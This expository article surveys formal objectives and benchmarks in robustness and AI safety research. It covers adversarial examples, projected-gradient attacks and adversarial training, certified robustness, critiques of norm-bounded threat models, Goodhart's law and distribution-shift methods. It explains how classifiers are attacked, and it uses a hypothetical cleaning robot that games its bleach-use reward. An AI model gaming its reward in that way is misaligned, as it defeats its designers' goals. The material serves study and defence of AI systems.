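# Formal objectives and benchmarks in AI robustness and safety research

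## Objectives, benchmarks and the claims they support

Robustness researchers study whether a trained machine learning system keeps working when its inputs change or when somebody tampers with them. AI safety researchers study, more broadly, how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Researchers in both fields often write the property they want as a formal objective, a mathematical expression whose value should indicate how fully a system has that property. They then track progress with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or inputs with a rule for scoring systems on them.

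This way of scoring systems came from machine learning at large. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which in the late 1980s needed a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. DARPA settled on concrete prediction problems, public data for building models, and scoring on data the builders had not seen.

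### From a wish to a claim

Take a program that receives a photograph and returns a label for what the photograph shows. Such a program is a classifier. Suppose its owner wishes that nobody could fool it by tampering slightly with the picture. Five steps lie between that wish and a published statement that some classifier is hard to fool, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took all five in one paper:

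1. The property wanted. If a person would see the same thing in the original and the altered picture, the classifier should give both the same, correct label.
2. The formal objective. The researchers fixed a perturbation set, the set of altered inputs that an attacker may make from a given original. In their case every pixel could move by a small fixed amount at most. The objective was the classifier's average penalty when the attacker always picks the most damaging picture in the set.
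3. The procedure that estimates it. Nobody can check every altered picture, so they searched for damaging ones with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the penalty, and pulls the picture back whenever it leaves the perturbation set.
4. The score. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, their best network still labelled more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of frogs, trucks, ships and the like, the figure was 46%.
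5. The claim. They wrote that the findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach".

Any two of these can differ. A rotated photograph looks the same to a person, but rotation usually changes some pixels by more than a per-pixel limit allows, and Mądry and colleagues left fuller notions of visual similarity to later work. Their search could also miss a damaging picture that a better search would find, so 89% is an optimistic estimate of the network's accuracy under the worst allowed change. Calling a network "secure" also claims more than that it is accurate when pixels change slightly. The researchers seem to have known how much their results depended on the search, since they published their code and invited others to attack the networks.

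### Training as the minimising of average loss

Ordinary training has a formal objective that does not account for attackers. A loss measures how bad a single answer is. Classifiers usually assign a probability to each possible label, and a common loss for them, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%.

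Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss on that example. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the data distribution, which says how probable each pair of input and label is. Ordinary training then aims at

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

In words: find the parameters that make the loss as small as possible on average over $\mathcal{D}$. Statisticians call this average the risk. Nobody has $\mathcal{D}$ itself, only examples drawn from it, so in practice the computer minimises the average over the $n$ training examples,

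$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

It does so by repeatedly taking a handful of examples, working out which small change to the parameters would lower the loss on them, and making that change.

Many robustness objectives modify the first of these expressions. A researcher can alter $x$ before the model receives it, replace $\mathcal{D}$ with a different distribution, or add a condition that the finished system must meet. The objective in the worked example above alters $x$ by putting a maximum over the attacker's choices inside the average.

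An objective that only averages error does not capture what a system's owner wants, because the average can be very low even when disastrous inputs lie close to almost every ordinary one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network that misread only 1.64% of unseen MNIST digits. They then searched for harmful changes to the images and found that changes of about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make the network misread every digit in the training set. Random noise of nearly twice that size produced an error rate of 0%. The harmful images are so rare among all the nearby images that ordinary sampling almost never finds one, so they barely affect the average.

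### Test sets, metrics and what a score supports

A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new examples, since it can memorise the training examples. Researchers therefore hold back a test set from training and score the finished model on it. The metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number. It can differ from the training loss. For example, accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a common metric, but few people train on it directly.

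A benchmark's metric can give full credit to a mostly wrong answer. In the ImageNet Challenge, for years the central contest in image classification, models sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would earn full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, and researchers put a good deal of effort into climbing it.

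What may one conclude from a score? Freiesleben and Zezulka put the answer as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measurement of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a list of assumptions and $I$ is the inference that the two together support. The most modest inference is that a model would do about as well on fresh examples from the same source. For that it is enough that the test examples had no influence on the model, that they are independent draws from one distribution, and that there are plenty of them.

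Each broader claim based on a benchmark score requires more assumptions. Expecting a similar score on other benchmarks for the same task requires evidence that scores stay similar across datasets and metrics. A claim about the task itself, such as image classification rather than just ImageNet, also requires an argument that the classes, images and metric capture the task. A recommendation to use the model depends as well on the consequences of its errors, its fairness to different groups and its wider effects. Authors seldom write these assumptions out, so a reader who sees only the score and the conclusion has to guess them.

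ImageNet scores can support a claim about which model is better without supporting one about how well it will do on new data. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, rankings in the ImageNet years generally carried over from one dataset to another, but absolute scores did not. Stable rankings are enough for an engineer choosing between two methods. They are less useful for safety, where the question is usually how often a system will fail, because even the top-ranked system may fail far too often. The same source adds that stable rankings cannot be counted on for today's language models, because on popular benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the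 comparison can change the order of the strong ones.

### Constructs and proxies

A construct is the attribute that a score should measure. Researchers can measure some constructs, such as a person's height, more or less directly. Other constructs cannot be observed directly, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), *Measurement and Fairness*, uses socioeconomic status as an example. A researcher might use income as a proxy for status, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the property wanted. Doing so requires an assumption about how income and status are related.

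Measuring a proxy can also go wrong, even when nobody is gaming it. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up a claimant's pay over a rolling one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments land in one window, appear to earn £2,000 a month instead of £1,000, and lose benefits as a result.

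Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to test for things, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits it to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to 445 benchmarks for language models. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, about which the benchmark's makers then make a claim. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. This scheme has no separate formula, and the metric, averaged over the questions, serves as the formal objective.

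Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it should. Most defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. A more careful metric cannot settle what harmlessness is, so someone has to choose a meaning first, and two benchmarks built on different choices may disagree without either containing a mistake. Tests of construct validity check for such disagreement, among other things, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that safety benchmarks for nominally the same concept often rank models quite differently.

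### Goodhart's law

A proxy may track its construct well enough until someone optimizes for it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical office-cleaning robot. The robot ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach consumption is a fair measure of cleaning. But if its designers reward it for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The correlation was real, but it held only for the ways of behaving that were common before bleach use earned a reward.

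The law bears on machine learning more than on most activities because, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes, to train a model is to make a measure the target. How much damage follows depends on the gap between measure and goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through about the simplest case there is, a measure $M$ that equals the goal $G$ plus a random discrepancy $\xi$:

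$$M = G + \xi.$$

If the discrepancy $\xi$ follows a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare, Goodhart's law is very weak. If large discrepancies are less rare than that, the highest values of $M$ can come more from $\xi$ than from $G$, and maximising $M$ can harm the goal. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising the proxy improves the true objective at first but makes it worse past some point.

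So "tends to" is the right strength for the law, and some evidence from leaderboards counts against a stronger version. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site where entrants repeatedly check their models against one held-out dataset while the organisers keep another for a single final ranking. If entrants had overfitted to the first dataset, their scores should have dropped on the second, but there was little sign of a substantial drop. This suggests that a contest score is a reasonable guide to performance on fresh data of the same kind. It doesn't show whether the contest's metric matched what the sponsor wanted, and a mismatch of that kind caused the failure of the robot with the bleach.

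### The practice in safety research

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs altered slightly to make a model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) interpreted these as a sign that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the underlying concepts. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues framed worries about AI accidents as problems that could be studied experimentally. They sorted these problems by whether the designer specified the wrong objective, had the right objective but found it impractical to evaluate often, or had the right objective but trained on poor data or with an inadequate model. Benchmarks for language models followed, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 that deal with safety. Many of these use a set of prompts as a proxy for safety, then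 reduce the model's responses to a numerical score.

Other researchers study AI safety without relying on formulas or benchmarks, and whether their methods are less rigorous is disputed. In conceptual argument, a researcher reasons from assumptions about a system and its incentives to what the system would do, often using an imagined case like the cleaning robot. Interpretability researchers study a model's internals; Szegedy and colleagues, for example, collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit of a network and looked for what the images had in common. In open-ended red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave without following a fixed list of prompts or failures. Researchers who study incidents start with a failure in a real deployment and trace its causes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) similarly compares three of the problems from the 2016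 list with real cases.

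## Worst-case error under small changes to the input

The average loss barely registers rare harmful inputs, so Mądry and colleagues put the attacker's maximum inside the average. In full, their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a change the attacker adds to the input $x$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may choose from. Adding each member of $\mathcal{S}$ to $x$ gives the perturbation set of $x$.

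The inner maximisation holds the parameters $\theta$ fixed and looks for the $\delta$ that does the most damage to one example, which is the problem of attacking a trained network. The outer minimisation is the problem of training a network so that even the best attack does little damage. The attacker chooses $\delta$ after seeing $\theta$, separately for each example. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1940s, looking for decision rules that minimise the maximum risk.

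If the objective is close to zero, hardly any input has an allowed change that fools the network. But the objective is an average over the data, so it can be low even if the attacker can always fool the network on a few inputs. Researchers usually report a count of errors instead of the loss. An example counts as an error if any allowed change makes the network wrong, and robust accuracy is the share of examples the network gets right under every allowed change.

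### Norm-bounded sets

Researchers have mostly defined $\mathcal{S}$ by a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change. They measure size with a norm, a rule that gives a length to a list of numbers, in this case the amounts by which the pixels move. Three choices are common (the last is not strictly a norm, but people treat it as one):

| Name | What may not exceed ε | What the attacker can do |
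|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | The largest change to any one pixel | Move every pixel a little |
| $\ell_2$ | The square root of the sum of squared changes | Move a few pixels far or many pixels slightly |
| $\ell_0$ | The number of pixels that change | Move a few pixels by any amount |

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the original reasoning for the per-pixel limit, $\ell_\infty$. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier shouldn't change its answer because of differences too small to be stored. In practice, researchers allowed much larger changes. Mądry and colleagues let each MNIST pixel move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each CIFAR-10 value by 8 steps out of 255.

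Sets like these also save labour. If no change in the set alters what the picture shows, every altered picture keeps the original's label, so a computer can generate and score any number of attacks without anyone checking the pictures.

### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear classifier, pencil and paper are enough to solve the inner maximisation. Suppose the task is to tell two digits apart, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The classifier multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. Its margin on an example is

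$$m = y\,(w\cdot x + b),$$

which is positive when the answer is correct.

An attacker who may move each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ should move every pixel the full distance, in whichever direction lowers the margin. Pixel $i$ then costs the classifier $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the worst-case margin is

$$m - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Let every weight be 0.05 in size and let the clean margin be 2.0. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ a single pixel takes off only 0.005, but all 784 together take off 3.92. The worst-case margin is 2.0 − 3.92 = −1.92, so the answer flips. Any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.051 would have done it. (The sum ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which would help the classifier somewhat.)

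Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically shifts by about 0.14. The shift an attacker can cause grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical random shift grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap between them widens as the number of pixels increases.

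With the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, one can put the worst-case margin straight into the training objective:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\!\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i| - y(w\cdot x+b))\big)\Big].$$

The maximum has disappeared, leaving ordinary training with a penalty on large weights inside the loss. In the example above, the attack raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.06. Real linear classifiers are about as fragile. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports one that distinguished threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, and an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised it to 99%.

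### Training against an attack

Deep networks have no such formula, so the attacker has to search. The simplest search treats the network as if it were linear near $x$. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel raises the loss, and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. Mądry and colleagues took many smaller steps instead:

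$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the perturbation set. This is the same projected gradient descent as before, though on the loss it is really an ascent. Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop:

1. Take a handful of training images and start each from a random point within its limit.
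2. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the perturbation set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. For MNIST the researchers took 40 steps of 0.01, and for CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of 2 (out of 255).
5. Hold the altered images fixed and change the network's parameters so that the loss on them falls. Then take the next handful.

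Step 5 needs justification because the worst altered image depends on the parameters, which have just changed. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that if the functions are smooth and the search has found a true maximum, a small parameter change that lowers the loss at that maximum also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds here, because the networks are not smooth and the search finds only an approximate maximum. The researchers relied on experiments instead, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

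They also checked whether the search was getting stuck by restarting it from 100,000 random points for several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were close together, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is fair evidence about gradient methods, though they conceded that such methods might miss isolated points with much higher loss.

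Some versions of the procedure that used less computation failed. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large $\varepsilon$ learned to handle the narrow range of images that those attacks produce, but had no resistance to the multi-step search. Small networks trained on the multi-step search assigned the same label to every image. Even in large networks, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on these images after ordinary training but only 87.3% after adversarial training.

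### Attacks and certificates as bounds

The MNIST network from that work kept 95.6% accuracy under the one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of the multi-step search, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. These tests used the same network and differed only in the effort of the search.

An attack therefore bounds the worst case from one side. If it finds a change that produces a loss of 3, the worst-case loss is at least 3, and if it finds nothing, a damaging change may still exist. A certificate, a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the model's answer on a given input, bounds it from the other side. For a whole test set this gives

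$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack},$$

where certified accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model is correct and a certificate exists.

The upper figure can be badly wrong. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.7$. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get more than about 10% of the digits right. The earlier paper had used only the one-step attack. Better attacks later lowered the figures for many other published defences.

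The worst case can be computed exactly for a linear classifier, and the two bounds then meet. For most networks of practical interest the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) puts the limit of exact methods at networks with about 100,000 internal activations. Conservative methods can handle larger networks by using approximations that never certify an unsafe input. One kind follows the perturbation set through the network and keeps, at each layer, a region certain to contain every activation the attacker could produce. If the final region lies wholly within one class, the certificate holds. But the regions are larger than necessary, so the method often fails to certify a safe input.

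### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues got certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs by certifying a smoothed classifier $g$, built from any base classifier $f$, rather than $f$ itself. To label an image, $g$ makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the pixels of each copy, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. Two earlier groups had proved looser guarantees for this method.

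Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning label to a noisy copy of $x$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every altered image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If $f$ were right on only 90% of the noisy copies, the radius would shrink to about 0.64. This is the formula for two classes. With more classes a sharper version also uses the probability of the runner-up, but the simple one remains valid.

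The proof goes back to the linear case. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Nobody knows where $f$ changes its answer, so consider every classifier that gives the winning label to a share $p$ of the original cloud, and find the one that loses most when the cloud shifts. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier the winning share falls from $p$ to

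$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee covers networks about whose internals one knows nothing. It is also the best possible guarantee of its kind, since $p$ alone does not justify a larger radius.

In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly either. The researchers ran 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to get a cautious lower estimate of $p$. This left a chance of at most 0.1% that a certificate was wrong, and it took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. They certified 500 test photographs with several noise levels. The best result at each radius was as follows:

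| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows the attacker to change one pixel by 255 steps, or a hundred pixels by 25 steps each. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph, it allows less than one step per value. More noise would make it possible to certify larger changes, but it also obscures more of the picture given to $f$, so accuracy falls. In 2019 the proofs covered only small changes, for about half of the photographs at the smallest radius and a minority at larger radii.

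*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reported that certificates had not got much closer to practical use by February 2025. Most methods still did not scale to large datasets or needed much more computation, and a wide gap remained between what certificates proved and what attacks achieved. The position was worse for large language models, which are far bigger. Their attackers can also write whatever they like rather than stay close to an original input, so a norm-bounded certificate has no obvious set of changes to cover. The upper bound was also loose, because automated attacks on language models still did worse than skilled people. Faster hardware may make certification faster, but the chatbots of 2026 still accept whatever a user types, so a certificate for small changes would not cover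 most attacks on them.

### Changes that people can see

In the min-max objective, the $y$ inside the maximum is the label of the original picture, so if an allowed change turns a 3 into a 5, the objective penalises the classifier for answering "5".

To test whether this happens, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits so that they looked like a different digit but stayed within the usual limits. For each of 100 test images, their program searched the dataset for the closest image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then moved the test image as far towards that neighbour as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that kept every pixel within the limit.

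Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit other than the original. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images. With a per-pixel limit of 0.3, the program's changes succeeded on 21% of images and the hand-made ones on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

The researchers then tested another group's network, which had been proven at least 87% accurate on the test set for every change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A classifier that never changed its answer would get close to these results, since people had changed their label on 37% of the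 program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but the network kept its answer fixed, as promised, even on images that no longer showed the original digit.

Lowering $\varepsilon$ reduces this problem but does not remove it. At a limit of 0.4, a person editing by hand can turn most digits into other digits, while at 0.3 this failed for three quarters of them. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against steadily larger limits, and the higher the limit, the less often the networks' labels for the altered images matched people's. But even networks trained against limits below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended network.

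*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by the same five researchers, illustrates the mechanism with a classifier that first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, with the cut at 0.5. If an attacker lightens a black pixel to 0.4, this step turns it black again, so most attacks are removed before the image reaches the network. But a person can see strokes drawn at 0.4, and the same step can turn two pictures that look like a 1 and a 4 into identical inputs. One published defence that binarises its inputs in this way had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the program's successful images at that limit.

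Such classifiers score well on the ordinary test set because MNIST's digits are centred and upright, and features that have little to do with a digit's shape can still predict it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset and hardly changes when the image is altered slightly. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, although those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended one.

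A better measure of distance would help, but the same researchers prove that defining a perfect one, and with it the ideal perturbation set, is as hard as the classification task it was supposed to help with. Under a perfect measure, any two pictures of the same thing would be closer together than any two pictures of different things, so one could classify a new picture by giving it the label of the nearest labelled picture.

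It is less certain how much of this applies to photographs. The experiment used MNIST because no other image task had classifiers that resisted such large changes. One of the researchers' ImageNet examples replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. That change has an $\ell_2$ length of 19, far beyond the radius of 3 in the smoothing results, so certificates that small are unlikely to cover a swapped object unless the object is tiny. Per-pixel limits are less reassuring, since a change of 16 steps out of 255 can be enough to make a photographed cat look like a shower curtain.

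### Real attackers and the case for a simple set

The criticism so far is that the perturbation set includes changes it should exclude. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue instead that it excludes nearly everything a real attacker would do. They found more than fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a norm limit. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, so Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for anyone who would attack under these rules.

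"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing case in which an attacker needs the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. In the field's favourite example, an attacker wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. The attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture. Malware authors need a program that runs and does its damage, so they have no reason to start with a random sample from the defender's dataset or stay close to it.

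The critics also describe an attack in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered inputs. In the CIFAR-10 case above, adversarial training raised this rate from about 5% to about 13%. Robustness inside the set may also give no protection against nearby attacks outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had then broken under its own rules, by altering only background pixels, by any amount. The digits remained perfectly legible, but the network's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, typically within six tries and without access to its internals.

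Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this line of research, was among the critics, but he disagreed with the others about the ordinary test set, which he considered an unrealistic picture of deployment too. An attacker can keep using one reliable error, so it matters how easy errors are to find as well as how common they are. He proposed weighting error on ordinary inputs and error under attack by how often attacks are likely to occur. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker who kept to the permitted changes. That figure assumes a ten-step attack came close to the worst case, but the method at least requires defenders to state how common they expect attacks to be, which they usually don't do.

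According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who proposed measuring error under small norm-bounded changes intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, not as a model of criminal attacks. They hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the best solutions instead optimised the metric directly and did not generalise to other kinds of attack.

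Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, gave the main reply in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They accept that the norm-bounded setting is very limited and that success in it does not imply success against realistic attackers. They defend it as a first test because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The set of allowed changes is also defined precisely enough for others to check claims about it. Jacobsen and colleagues criticise the setting but also call it a useful benchmark task.

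Carlini and colleagues also give an argument for worst-case analysis that doesn't assume an attacker. Suppose a system fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might find one quickly. On this view, worst-case analysis is a way to look for rare accidents, so it doesn't matter much whether a real attacker would obey the norm limit.

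The first-test argument seems right for an attacker who can set every pixel, such as someone uploading a file, because that attacker can make any small change and many others. It is weaker for someone with a sticker and a road sign, who cannot adjust individual pixels in the car's camera. The argument also gives good reason to distrust a model with low robust accuracy at a modest $\varepsilon$, but much less reason to trust one with high robust accuracy. Training models to pass at ever larger values of $\varepsilon$, as researchers did on MNIST, can produce a classifier that is insensitive to the difference between a 3 and a 5.

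## Error when the data change

A model can fail without being attacked, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a wildlife camera is moved to a forest with different light. Such changes make the data a model is used on differ from its training data, which is called a distribution shift. Norm-bounded objectives alter individual inputs but keep the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ fixed, whereas objectives for distribution shift replace $\mathcal{D}$ itself. The future data are not available during training, so each distribution-shift objective relies on an assumption about how they will differ from the training data.

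### Worst distributions and worst groups

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a family $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet, and minimises the largest expected loss over that family:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Often $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. This assumes that the future distribution belongs to $\mathcal{Q}$. A small family may exclude the real shift, while a large one includes distributions that will never occur, and guarding against them usually increases error on the data that do.

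A more concrete version divides the data into known groups, such as patients from different hospitals, and minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A low worst-group loss therefore survives any change in the groups' proportions. It guarantees nothing about a new group, or about an old group whose members change. Somebody also has to record which group each training example belongs to.

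Suppose 95% of cases belong to a large group, on which model A is 97% accurate, and 5% belong to a small group, on which it is 40% accurate. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 94.2%. Compare it with a model B that gives up some accuracy on the large group:

| | Large group | Small group | Average at 95:5 | Average at 50:50 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 40% | 94.2% | 68.5% | 40% |
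| Model B | 90% | 80% | 89.5% | 85% | 80% |

Model A has the better average when the small group makes up less than about 15% of cases. An owner who expects the proportions to stay at 95:5 might still choose B, because a 60% error rate for one set of patients may be unacceptable however few they are.

### Predictors that are optimal in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses differences between training environments to work out which patterns to trust. Let $h$ turn an input into features, let $c$ be a classifier that reads those features, and let $R_e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

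$$\min_{h,c}\;\sum_e R_e(c\circ h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c\in\arg\min_{c'}R_e(c'\circ h)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The objective is to find features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. This assumes that a relationship that holds in all of them will also hold in a new one, and that the training environments differ enough to reveal relationships that won't.

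Colored MNIST, the standard illustration, sorts handwritten digits into two classes and gives each digit one of two colours. Its makers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time. The colour is a better guide during training, but it reverses in the test environment:

| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
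|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training favours colour, which is right 85% of the time on average. Minimising the error of the worse training environment also favours colour, which is right 80% of the time there, compared with 75% without it. This doesn't protect against the reversed environment, which isn't a mixture of the other two. IRM rejects colour because the best prediction from it differs between environments. A colour that implies a label with 90% confidence in one implies it with 80% in the other. Without such a difference, IRM would have no basis for rejecting colour. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, notes that IRM reduces to ordinary training when the environments are statistically identical and tends to do better as they differ more.

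The constraint is hard to enforce in a neural network. IRMv1, the version people usually run, replaces the classifier $c$ with a single number that multiplies the network's output. It adds a penalty if changing that number slightly would lower the loss in any environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that this weaker condition can accept predictors that the original objective would reject.

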